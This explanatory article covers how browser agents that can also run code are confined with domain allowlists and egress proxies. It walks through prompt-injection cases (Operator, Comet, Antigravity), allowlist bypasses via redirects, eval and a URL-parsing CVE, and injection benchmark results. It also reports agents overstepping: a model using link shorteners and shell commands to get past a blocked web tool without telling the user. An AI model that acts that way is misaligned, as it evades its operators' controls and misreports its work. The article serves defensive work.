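# Restricting browser automation agents: domain allowlists and the separation of browsing from code execution

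## What is a browser agent, and what can go wrong when it can also run code?

A browser agent is a program in which a language model chooses browser actions (open, click, type, read) and ordinary software carries them out. Commercial examples include OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Other people build their own, often with Playwright, Microsoft's open-source library for controlling browsers. Browser agents are useful because they can operate websites built for people, including those with no API. Some can also run code, either because the operator gave them a shell or because the browser tool includes a scripting function.

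Suppose a bookkeeper asks a browser agent that can run code to log in to a supplier's portal, download last quarter's invoices and total them in Python. The agent needs a password, a live session and a place to run scripts, and it has to read pages and files written by outsiders, though few people would call this routine job dangerous.

### The agent loop

The basic design of a browser agent is a loop. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for confining these agents, describes it roughly as follows. The software captures the state of the current browser tab and sends it to the model. The model picks the next action from a fixed set, such as click, scroll or navigate, and supplies the address or the number of the page element to act on. Playwright or a similar library performs that action in the browser. The cycle then repeats until the task is complete.

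The model needs the page in a form it can process, which means a screenshot, text, or both. Playwright MCP offers Playwright's functions to a language model as tools, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and it relies mainly on text. It reads the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers keep for screen readers. The supplier's invoice page might come out like this:

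```
- heading "Invoices" [level=1]
- link "Invoice 4471" [ref=e12]
- button "Download all" [ref=e15]
- text: "Payment due within 30 days"
```

To fetch the files, the model outputs a click on e15. Playwright finds the matching button, clicks it and returns a fresh snapshot.

This saves a lot of text. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) shows a form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only about two entries in the tree. Vardanyan founded a browser-agent company and writes from running its product. Screenshots keep the visual layout, but he found that vision models often missed small targets such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. The tree also has gaps, for instance where developers left buttons unlabelled or where a dialog covers other elements, so his system combines the tree with screenshots. With either format, hostile text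 that a stranger put on the page can still reach the model.

A browser agent's actions mean little on their own. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer, and Meng and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to write a sensible rule about clicks.

The code tool works the same way. The model writes a shell command or script, and software runs it in the code environment (the container, virtual machine or computer where the agent's commands execute) and returns the output to the model. For the bookkeeper, the model would write a short Python script to extract the amounts from the downloaded invoices and add them up.

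An operator can have a code tool without realizing it. Playwright MCP has a function, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, that runs arbitrary JavaScript in the Playwright server's process, outside the web page. Playwright's documentation calls it "RCE-equivalent", meaning that it amounts to remote code execution, the ability to run any program on somebody else's machine. The maintainers advise enabling it only for trusted clients, but a trusted client can still pass on a call that a hostile page prompted.

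### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that the model treats as an instruction although its user never gave it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also results from mixing trusted and untrusted text. The software joins the user's request and the page's content into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts have authority. Developers can't simply remove the model's ability to follow written instructions, because that ability is what makes it useful.

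Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone attacks a model directly to get forbidden output. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as merely a source of embarrassing answers and overlook the risk to the user.

Attackers can put instructions for the agent in a page's visible text, but they have also hidden them in white letters on a white background and in HTML comments. An experimental interface called WebMCP lets a page register its own tools for the agent, and Playwright's maintainers tell users to treat the names, descriptions and results of those tools as untrusted input.

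An injection can lead to theft when an agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. His 2025 essay is mostly about people who create this combination by accident as they add separate tools, such as one for email and another for code repositories. Meng and colleagues observe that a browser agent meets all three conditions just by being able to view and operate pages. In the invoice task, the portal holds the company's prices and perhaps its bank details, a supplier's message or a note on an invoice is untrusted content, and any form the agent submits or address it opens can send data out.

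The same paper describes a real attack of this kind on Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent. A user asked Operator to investigate an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anybody can post on a public project. Text in the issue led the agent to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to a domain the attacker controlled. The agent had permission to take every one of these steps, and the attacker exploited no software flaw.

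A code tool increases these risks. It may expose more private data, such as files and access keys in the code environment, and a script can send data out over its own network connections without using the browser. Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, but code can also do other damage, such as deleting a folder.

### Six harms

The possible harms fall into six overlapping kinds. They need different defences, because a measure that stops one can be useless against another.

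1. The agent ends up on a site the user never intended. Users often name no address at all. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, by the Chrome security team, gives the example of a request that mentions only "my youtube account" and leaves the model to infer where to go. A bookkeeper who writes "get the invoices from our supplier" depends on the same inference. A lookalike domain, a redirect or a link in a message could each take the browser somewhere else.

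2. Data that the agent has read goes to someone who should not have it. The technical word is exfiltration, and the Operator case is an instance. It doesn't have to look like an upload. Willison points out that loading an image is enough, or showing the user a link to click, because the request for an address can carry the stolen text.

3. Someone misuses a logged-in session. The agent acts with the user's cookies, so the website takes it for the user, and Playwright MCP preserves login state between sessions unless the operator changes the setting. Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, a browser maker, attacked Comet: the user asked for a summary of a page, and hidden text on that page made the agent fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. Browsers normally keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading data that belongs to another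 origin (the scheme, host and port of an address taken together). An agent that reads one site and then acts on another goes around that barrier. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a security blog's account of a University of Washington study, an injection on one page could turn the agent into a means of reading other sites' data in four of the seven agentic browsers tested.

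4. A page exploits a flaw in the browser and runs code on the machine. Here the attacker doesn't have to fool the model at all, because loading the page is enough. The evidence that such flaws remain is indirect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who says that each round of AI-assisted hardening has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. In the same statement he says that the newest model roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery metrics, so the supply has not run out. Not every bug allows a takeover. One that does would expose whatever else sits on that computer, which in a careless set-up includes the scripts and the keys.

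5. Text from a page leads the agent to run harmful commands. PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated a close relative of this on Antigravity, Google's AI coding environment. As Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, relays it, a poisoned integration guide on the web led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and to send them out through a browser sub-agent. So one page set off both halves of the system. For the bookkeeper the carrier could be an invoice, if the model reads its text while working out how to parse it.

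6. The browser or the code reaches internal addresses. These include localhost, which is the machine itself, and the devices, databases and administration pages of a private network. An outsider can't contact them, but the agent is already inside. Programs that listen on such addresses often trust whoever connects. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, the advice to builders is to treat localhost listeners with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Playwright MCP can itself run as a server on a localhost port, so the software that drives the browser may be one of the things worth protecting.

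### Why the limits sit outside the model

The obvious remedy would be a model that ignores injected instructions, and there has been progress towards one. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, single strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and series of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In May 2026 Anthropic reported far lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, about 0.1% for a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker.

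Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives newer figures from a different Gray Swan test. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. TechFeed reports that this test replaced the earlier one because Claude models had nearly saturated it, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The card also lists success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. According to TechFeed, Anthropic also helped develop the test.

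The most relevant evidence on browser agents comes from an internal Anthropic test with 129 environments, each containing an attack that the model was sure to encounter. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment. Anthropic tested every model both with and without "auto mode", which adds detectors for malicious incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions.

| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
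| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero success rates, which are impressive but call for caution. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts would still fit a true rate of about 0.2% if the attempts were independent, and ten tries at the same environment are not independent. Auto mode belongs to Anthropic's own products, so the results without safeguards are probably more relevant to somebody who connects a model to Playwright directly. In those results, a good score on one kind of task evidently doesn't carry over to another. Mythos 5 was among the most robust models on the Gray Swan test, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15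 attempts, but it failed in nearly a third of attempts in the browser.

Results in coding environments were similar. Only 0.56% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker got through at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's extra detectors cut that to 4. The company reasonably notes that this set-up favours the attacker, since a real one wouldn't know the target system and would risk detection by trying so often. But a real attacker can put the same text in front of many agents, and at a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand visits yield one success on average.

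Little has changed since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that in agent settings, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Academic work points to a gap between known and adaptive attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models whose hardened versions fell for off-the-shelf injections less than 0.5% of the time, on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots. PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in finding such attacks, claims that its November 2026 benchmark, *FrontierBreach*,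 includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Independent figures for browser use are scarce. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026, only Anthropic's gave an injection rate for browser use.

Willison remarks that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade. Vardanyan considers even a 1% attack success rate unacceptable for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems. Both are judgements, and a bookkeeper's employer might accept more risk than a bank would. But an operator can't set the success rate, and can't know what it is for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

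Even a model that never fell for a hostile page could still be used to steal data, as an exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. An internal red-team researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that resembled routine set-up instructions. One step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs. The instruction came from the user rather than a web page, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch, and Anthropic's engineers concede that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. They think the only defence that works in such a case is to restrict the agent's environment, with file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach and controls on egress, the network traffic that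 leaves the machine.

Agents can also overstep when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but its documentation for managed agents states that model behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

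The other traditional safeguard is to ask a person to approve each step, but it becomes less effective as requests accumulate. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw.

That leaves limits that hold whatever the model outputs. The two main ones are a domain allowlist, which is a list of the only domains the software lets the agent contact, and separate environments for the browser and the code. Both are needed, because restricting one tool does little if the other has an open connection. Anthropic recorded a small example while monitoring its own use of Opus 5 before release. When its web tool could not open a website, a near-final version of the model used shell commands to fetch the address, although its instructions prohibited this, and did not tell the user.

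## How does an allowlist inside the browser tool work, and what does it miss?

The easiest place to put a domain allowlist is in the software that drives the browser. The operator changes nothing on the network and often adds only one line of configuration. But products differ greatly in what they check against the list, and this is rarely clear from the option's name. Some check only the addresses the model asks to open. Others check every new page the browser loads, and a few check every request a page makes, including those for images and fonts.

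### Three places for the check

The simplest way to enforce an allowlist is to check it at the tool level. When the model calls a tool to open an address, the software compares the address with the list before running the tool. Claudezilla, a small project for controlling Firefox, takes this approach. Claudezilla's *Security* lists two tools that refuse unlisted domains, one for navigating and one for opening a window.

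A browser agent can change pages in many ways, and most don't involve typing an address. Meng and colleagues ran into this with Browser Use, an open-source library for building browser agents. They wanted to see whether forbidding the agent to navigate to a site such as Hacker News, where the Operator attack found the user's email address, would protect that site. In their preliminary experiments, the agent got around the ban by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

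That test banned a single destination, but an allowlist on the same tool would have the same weakness. If an allowed page links to a site that isn't on the list, the agent can click the link, and a click includes no address for the software to check. Meng and colleagues conclude that nobody could list and block every sequence of actions that leads to a given page, so they moved their own check to the web requests that the actions cause.

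A navigation-level check closes this hole because it runs whenever the browser is about to load a new page, whether the model typed the address or clicked a link. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, has an experimental option of this kind. According to Browserbase's *Allowed Domains*, the option covers only the top frame, meaning the page whose address appears in the address bar. It doesn't block pages embedded in that page, or the images, scripts and background requests it loads. It also ignores addresses that don't start with http or https, such as file:// addresses, which open files on the machine where the browser runs.

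The tool has to check new windows separately, because a page can open one without changing its own address. In July 2026 Browserbase added a domain policy to Stagehand, its open-source automation library. According to the company's announcement, *domain policies in stagehand*, the policy also closes popups that break the rules.

For the bookkeeper, a check on page navigation would keep the agent off a lookalike of the supplier's portal, but it would do much less to prevent data theft. As Willison pointed out, the address of an image can carry stolen text, and a check on top-level pages never examines that address. To catch this, the software has to check every request, which both Playwright MCP and a newer tool called agent-browser try to do.

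### Playwright MCP's origin lists

Playwright MCP has two options for restricting which origins the browser may request, `--allowed-origins` and `--blocked-origins`. Each takes a semicolon-separated list. Without either option, the browser may request any origin. If the operator sets only the blocklist, the browser may still request any origin not on it. If the operator sets both, the software checks the blocklist first, so an origin on both lists stays blocked.

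An allowlist for the invoice task might start like this:

```
--allowed-origins "https://portal.supplier.example;https://files.supplier.example"
```

The early 2026 documentation lists two formats for an entry, a full origin (with a port if necessary) and an origin with a wildcard port, such as `http://localhost:*`. It mentions no wildcard for subdomains, so it is safest to list each subdomain separately.

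Playwright's *Configuration*, as it stood in November 2026, describes the lists as "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary". The reasons it gives are that the lists don't affect redirects and that someone can deliberately work around them.

A redirect is a server reply that sends the browser to a different address, and the browser normally follows it automatically. Login systems, link shorteners and the "you are leaving our site" pages that some companies put in front of external links all use redirects. Suppose the supplier's portal has such a page. The agent clicks a link, and the first request passes because it goes to an allowed origin, but the reply redirects the browser to another domain. Playwright MCP's list doesn't block that second request. An attacker wouldn't need to control the portal, only to find a page on it that forwards visitors.

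Playwright's maintainers don't describe the deliberate workarounds, but the scripting function `browser_run_code_unsafe` offers an obvious one, because the origin lists only limit what the browser requests and the function can run code that doesn't go through the browser. The lists are therefore of little use unless the operator leaves that function off. For real isolation, the maintainers refer users to the permissions in the MCP client, the program that connects the model to its tools and can refuse to pass on a call.

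An older Playwright page, *Networking and Security*, which was online in November 2025, gave a much stronger warning: "Never use Playwright or Playwright MCP to browse untrusted web content." The maintainers' reason was that web content can escape the browser and run code on the machine. The same page then introduced the origin lists as a way to keep an agent on trusted content. This suggests that the lists suit an operator who already trusts every site on them and wants to catch the model's mistakes. If the model guesses the wrong address for the supplier, the list will probably stop it, but it offers far less protection against someone who is trying to get past it.

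The `--allowed-hosts` setting controls which host names the Playwright server itself answers to and, despite its name, doesn't limit which websites the browser can visit. It protects against DNS rebinding, an attack in which an outside website makes its own domain name point to a local machine. A separate setting restricts access to local files. According to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, that version, from January 2026, limited navigation to http, https, about and data addresses and blocked file:// by default. The maintainers also count this guardrail among the convenience defences.

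### How agent-browser covers more channels

agent-browser is a command-line program from Vercel Labs with which a language model can control a browser. Its allowlist arrived in early 2026 as part of a package of security features, as release notes in NewReleases' *github vercel-labs/agent-browser v0.15.0* record. The list is off by default. With it on, the program tries to control every way in which a page can contact the outside, and it needs several methods, because no single one covers them all. The maintainers describe the current design in agent-browser's *Security*.

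| What a page can use | Purpose | What agent-browser does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | Loading a new page | Intercepts the request in the browser and refuses unlisted domains |
| Sub-resources | Images, scripts, stylesheets, fonts and background requests | Intercepts them in the same way |
| WebSocket | A two-way connection that stays open, for chat or live prices | Replaces the page's function for opening one |
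| EventSource | A stream of updates from a server to the page | Replaces the page's function for opening one |
| `sendBeacon` | A short message to a server, often as the page closes | Makes the call return `false` for unlisted domains |
| Workers | Scripts that run in the background | Loads a guard into the worker before its own code |
| WebRTC | Direct connections for calls and data | Disables it entirely |

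The first method uses the DevTools protocol, the interface through which outside software controls a Chromium browser. The source code of *agent-browser 0.19.0*, a version from March 2026 available on Docs.rs, shows how it works. The program has the browser pause every request, compares the host name in the address with the allowlist, and then lets the request continue or makes it fail. This is the sturdiest part of the design because the program makes the decision outside the page, so a script on the page has no direct way to change it.

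agent-browser handles WebSocket, EventSource and `sendBeacon` differently, by replacing the browser's built-in functions with versions that check the host first. A small script makes the replacements before the page's own scripts start. If the supplier's portal tried to open a WebSocket to an unlisted domain, the replacement function would raise a security error.

The maintainers call the blocking of WebSocket and EventSource "best-effort", and the reason is simple. The guard is JavaScript, and it shares the page with all the other JavaScript there. Scripts in the same page have much the same powers, so one of them could in theory put the original functions back. The maintainers tie this risk to a group of commands called `eval`, with which an agent can run its own JavaScript in a page or add scripts to it. They advise operators to deny that group with a policy file. For the invoice task,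 the file could read:

```json
{
  "default": "allow",
  "deny": ["eval", "upload"]
}
```

The maintainers' sample policy also denies downloads, which would be sensible for many tasks but would stop the bookkeeper from downloading her invoices. Since October 2026, a missing or broken policy file blocks every command. Earlier versions ran commands without the policy if they couldn't read the file.

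Denying `eval` stops the agent from adding scripts, but the website's own scripts still run. Against a page that is hostile from the start, the maintainers' other advice, to limit traffic at the operating system level as well, probably matters more.

Workers run apart from the page and don't inherit the replaced functions, so agent-browser wraps each worker's code in a short program that installs the guard first. Some websites have a content security policy, a set of rules about which code may run on their pages, that blocks this wrapper. The worker then doesn't start, which may break a feature of the site but keeps the worker from running without the guard.

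The software disables WebRTC connections entirely because it can't check them against the allowlist. To find a route for a direct connection, two browsers first contact helper servers, known as STUN and TURN servers. Neither this traffic nor the related DNS lookups, which translate domain names into numerical addresses, pass through the request interception. Page scripts can't restore WebRTC by redefining the disabled function. When the software starts Chrome on the operator's own machine, it also switches off the direct UDP traffic that WebRTC would use. Video calls stop working as a result, but few supplier portals would be affected.

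The guards also have to be in place before any page runs, so agent-browser doesn't allow the allowlist to be used with an already open browser, an existing Chrome profile or a saved session. The bookkeeper couldn't point the agent at her everyday Chrome, where she is already logged in to the portal. The agent would have to start with a fresh browser and log in again. Cloud browsers still leave a gap, because the provider's software may load something before agent-browser connects, when it is too late to block it. Safari and iOS lack the necessary controls, so agent-browser rejects the option there.

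These protections were added over several months. The source code from March intercepts requests and replaces the three functions, but the same file has no guard for WebRTC or workers. It also allows every domain when the list is empty, whereas the current version reports an error. According to agent-browser's *Changelog*, version 0.32.0 closed the WebRTC bypasses on 15 July 2026 and extended the list to workers, popups and restored sessions. Since version 0.39.2, from 22 October, the command for opening a page has reported an error when the page redirects to a blocked host.

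agent-browser can also run as an MCP server, in which case the model fills in the arguments of each tool. Before version 0.41.0, released on 28 October, even an argument meant to describe a page element could contain a new domain list, which the program would use instead of the operator's. This defeated the purpose of the allowlist, which is to restrict the browser whatever the model outputs. The program now rejects such calls, so anyone who relies on the list should use version 0.41.0 or later.

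The frequent repairs show how hard it is to restrict a browser from the outside, one channel at a time. They don't necessarily mean the tool is worse than others, which may have similar gaps that nobody has documented. Chrome's developers are testing a list that the browser itself enforces. According to Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial*, the list covers navigations, redirects, background requests, WebRTC and several less familiar channels together. But it is meant for websites that want to restrict their own pages, so an operator who sends an agent to somebody else's portal can't set it.

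Even an allowlist that covered every channel would govern only the browser. If a page exploits a flaw and takes over the browser, checks that rely on the browser to enforce them may fail. agent-browser's maintainers write that their allowlist "is not an operating-system firewall", and they recommend host, container or network controls for anyone who needs a boundary below the browser. One such control is an egress proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic has to pass through.

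### How address matching goes wrong

Whichever requests the software examines, it has to decide whether an address matches an entry on the list. That is harder than it looks, because a web address has more parts than people usually notice:

```
https://user:password@portal.supplier.example:443/invoices
```

The browser connects to the host, `portal.supplier.example`. The text before the @ sign is a user name and password, which some older systems still accept in this form. The number after the host is the port, which is 443 by default for HTTPS.

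Browser Use, the browser agent library from Meng and colleagues' test, got this wrong in its `allowed_domains` option up to version 0.1.44. The error is now listed as CVE-2025-47241. OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, explains that the code removed the port by cutting the address at the first colon and keeping what came before. In an address with a user name and password, the first colon comes after the user name, so the code compared the user name with the allowlist while the browser went to the real host. An attacker could use an allowed domain as the user name and send the agent anywhere, including to services on the operator's own machine.

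The security firm ARIMLABS.AI found the error by reading the source code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). GitHub's advisory, which OSV reproduces, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), rates it 4.0, or medium. The severity surely depends partly on where the agent runs. The flaw could expose a good deal on an office computer with internal services nearby, but would expose less in an empty container.

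Version 0.1.45 fixed this flaw. In a later copy of the project's tests on Glama, a site that lists MCP servers, the check must refuse several addresses with an allowed domain in the user-name part, including some with encoded characters, and still accept a genuine user name and password for an allowed host. Developers can avoid this kind of error by using a URL parser to extract the host instead of splitting the text themselves. agent-browser's March code does this and refuses any address the parser can't read.

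Mistakes in matching subdomains are harder to notice. A check that a host ends in `example.com` would also accept `notexample.com`, which anyone could register, so the code must also check for the dot that separates a subdomain from `example.com`. The same entry also has different meanings in different products. Browser Use's *All Parameters* lists that library's current rules, and Google's *URL blocklist filter format* describes the address filter that administrators can set in Chrome.

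| Product | Hosts that the entry `example.com` covers | Subdomains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent-browser | That host only | `*.example.com`, which includes `example.com` itself |
| Browser Use | That host only, and only over HTTPS | `*.example.com`, which includes `example.com` itself |
| Browserbase | The host and all its subdomains | Automatic |
| Chrome's address filter | The host and all its subdomains | Automatic, unless a dot precedes the entry |
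| Playwright MCP | Expects a full origin, such as `https://example.com` | One entry for each |

An operator who copies a list from agent-browser to Browserbase would therefore allow every subdomain without meaning to. Copying in the other direction would probably break the site. Browser Use switches to a faster lookup that doesn't support wildcards once the list has 100 or more domains, so a wildcard entry that worked in a short list can stop working in a long one.

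A wildcard at the end of a domain name is more dangerous than one at the start. An entry such as `example.*` would match a company's national sites, but it would also match the same name under an ending that a stranger could own. Browser Use doesn't allow such entries.

In agent-browser's March code, the check compares host names and ignores the port. This matters mainly for internal addresses and makes little difference for public websites. The bookkeeper's agent doesn't need `localhost`, but a developer who allows it so that an agent can test one local program also lets that agent reach every other web service on the machine, perhaps including the one that controls the browser. Playwright MCP's format lets the operator name a single port, which is safer than using its port wildcard.

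When an address matches both the allowlist and the blocklist, Playwright MCP blocks it but Browser Use allows it. So if someone allows a whole company domain in Browser Use and then tries to block one sensitive subdomain, the block has no effect.

An option's name can also make an agent seem more restricted than it is. In Browser Use's cloud service, a stored password can have a setting called `allowedDomains`, which determines where the agent may type that password. Browser Use warns that the setting is not an allowlist for navigation or network traffic.

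### Which domains does the supplier's portal need?

Modern websites usually load some of their scripts, fonts and images from content-delivery networks (CDNs), which store copies of files on servers around the world. A request-level allowlist blocks these files unless the operator also lists the CDNs' domains. agent-browser's maintainers warn that pages will break otherwise, and their sample list includes `cdn.jsdelivr.net`, `fonts.googleapis.com` and `fonts.gstatic.com`.

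Suppose the supplier's portal serves its pages from `portal.supplier.example`, loads a script library from jsDelivr and fonts from Google, and keeps the invoices on `files.supplier.example`. The bookkeeper first allows only the portal's domain.

The login page opens, but the script library is missing. If the portal needs it to fetch the list of invoices, the page may show a heading with nothing below it. Playwright or agent-browser would then give the model a snapshot without the "Download all" button, and the model could reasonably infer that there were no invoices last quarter. Reporting that to the bookkeeper would be worse than showing an error message, because the bookkeeper might believe it. In other portals, the button would appear but do nothing.

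With jsDelivr on the allowlist, the invoices appear, but the downloads fail because the files are on a different subdomain. It is better for the bookkeeper to add that one subdomain than to allow `*.supplier.example`, which would also admit any other site the supplier runs under that domain, such as a customer forum where strangers can post.

The fonts can stay off the allowlist. Without them, the browser uses a standard typeface, and a text snapshot of the page doesn't change. An agent that works from screenshots could have more trouble if the portal uses a font for its icons, because the download symbol might appear as an empty box.

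That leaves three domains:

```
--allowed-domains "portal.supplier.example,files.supplier.example,cdn.jsdelivr.net"
```

If the portal sends users to a separate login service, that service's domain has to go on the list too. The simplest way to find all the required domains is for a person to do the task once on the real portal, without the allowlist, and look at which domains the browser contacted. agent-browser can display these requests or save them to a file. The list can become outdated. If the supplier moved its scripts to another CDN, the agent would fail on a page that worked the day before.

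A navigation-level check would save the bookkeeper most of this work. Browserbase's option lets scripts and fonts load from anywhere, so she would only need to list the sites the agent navigates to. However, an image or background request could also carry the supplier's prices to any domain. For a portal full of confidential figures, a request-level list seems worth the extra hour.

None of these settings apply to the last step of her task, because the Python script that totals the invoices doesn't go through the browser.

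## How does an allowlist at the network level work, and what does it miss?

A network-level allowlist checks the connections that leave the agent's environment. It covers every program in that environment, including Python scripts, and treats a connection the same way whether a click, an image or a background request caused it. The usual tool is an egress proxy, which allows or refuses each connection.

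### One request, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper's browser runs in a container that can reach the network only through an egress proxy. The agent clicks "Invoices", and the browser has to load a page from `https://portal.supplier.example`.

A browser normally starts with a DNS lookup, but if someone has configured it to use a proxy, it usually leaves the lookup to the proxy. It connects to the proxy and sends a short request in plain text:

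```
CONNECT portal.supplier.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy compares the host name with its list. If the name isn't there, the proxy returns an error. If it is there, the proxy looks up the address, connects to the server and reports that the connection is ready. After that it only passes bytes back and forth. The browser and the portal agree on their encryption keys through this tunnel, so the proxy can't read the password, the invoices or even the page's path.

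Other networks intercept the traffic without any proxy setting in the browser. The browser then looks up the server's address itself and opens an encrypted connection to it. A filter along the way can still read the host name, because the browser normally includes it in its first message, before encryption starts, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server uses this field to choose which certificate to present, since one server often hosts many websites.

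Either way, a redirect to another host needs a new connection, which the proxy also checks. This closes the redirect gap in Playwright MCP's origin lists. The proxy checks connections for popups, images and WebSockets in the same way, and no script on the page can change the result.

### Closing the other exits

Many programs read their proxy settings from two environment variables, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but a program can ignore them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists curl, pip, npm and git among the tools that use the variables, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. Playwright's server runs on Node.js, so code that a model runs there through `browser_run_code_unsafe` could bypass the proxy by accident.

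The operator can enforce the proxy by removing the container's network access. Docker, the most common container software, does this with the option `--network none`. The operator then gives the container one connection to the outside, a Unix socket (a special file through which programs on one machine exchange data) that leads to a proxy. A program that ignores the proxy setting gets an error, because direct connections and DNS lookups fail inside the container. Anthropic describes an equivalent setup in which a virtual machine has no external network interface and reaches the proxy through a virtual socket.

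A configured allowlist can also have no effect. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has separate switches for network access and for the proxy that enforces the domain rules. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if network access is on and the proxy is off, commands have unrestricted direct access to the network. Both are off by default.

A network allowlist also misses traffic from programs it doesn't cover. The firewall in GitHub's Copilot coding agent applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, and GitHub says it doesn't cover MCP servers. It therefore wouldn't restrict a browser that runs through Playwright MCP. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a similar limit in Claude Code, where the sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes but not Claude Code's other tools. In both cases the operator needs a separate restriction for the browser.

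Network rules also don't apply if the sandbox fails to start. When its sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, unless the operator sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, uses Anthropic's sandbox for its own agents, and its *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the same fallback. Administrators can require the sandbox, but a project with its own container image controls the program that the sandbox check looks for. GitLab recommends a firewall on the host, or the equivalent in Kubernetes, to limit what jobs from such projects can reach.

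### GitHub's Agent Workflow Firewall

GitHub built a more thorough firewall, the Agent Workflow Firewall, for GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs on temporary machines called runners. Unlike the Copilot firewall, it covers MCP servers that run beside the agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains how it works.

The firewall starts two containers on a private Docker network called `awf-net`, one for the proxy program Squid and one for the agent. Before the agent starts, a set-up script adds rules inside the agent's container with iptables, the Linux tool for filtering and redirecting network traffic. The rules redirect all connections to ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, to Squid. Because the operating system does the redirecting, programs need no proxy setting. If a program sets `NO_PROXY=*`, which normally exempts every address from the proxy, its web traffic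 still goes to Squid.

Changing these rules requires a Linux privilege called `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. The set-up script needs it, but an agent that had it could delete the rules, so the container drops the privilege before the agent starts.

Squid checks the requested host against a blocklist and then against the allowlist. If the host is on neither list, Squid refuses the request with a 403 error. It doesn't decrypt the traffic unless the operator enables decryption.

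GitHub adds another set of rules on the runner, outside both containers. Docker applies them to all traffic that leaves `awf-net`, including traffic from any containers the agent starts.

| Traffic | Rule on the runner |
| --- | --- |
| From Squid to any address | Allow |
| From other containers to the approved DNS servers | Allow |
| From other containers to Squid | Allow |
| Everything else | Drop |

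These outer rules make most failures safe. If Squid crashes, connections time out. If the redirection inside the container never takes effect, traffic goes directly toward the internet and the runner drops it. Only someone with root access to the runner could remove the outer rules. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets, and because each job gets a fresh runner. The second reason wouldn't apply to the bookkeeper's office computer, which isn't replaced after each job.

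GitHub considered giving the agent a network namespace (a separate set of network connections) with no outside access, but rejected this because every child process of an MCP server would need its own setup. Anthropic's sandbox uses namespaces on Linux, and its child processes inherit the restrictions, so the problem is probably specific to GitHub's arrangement.

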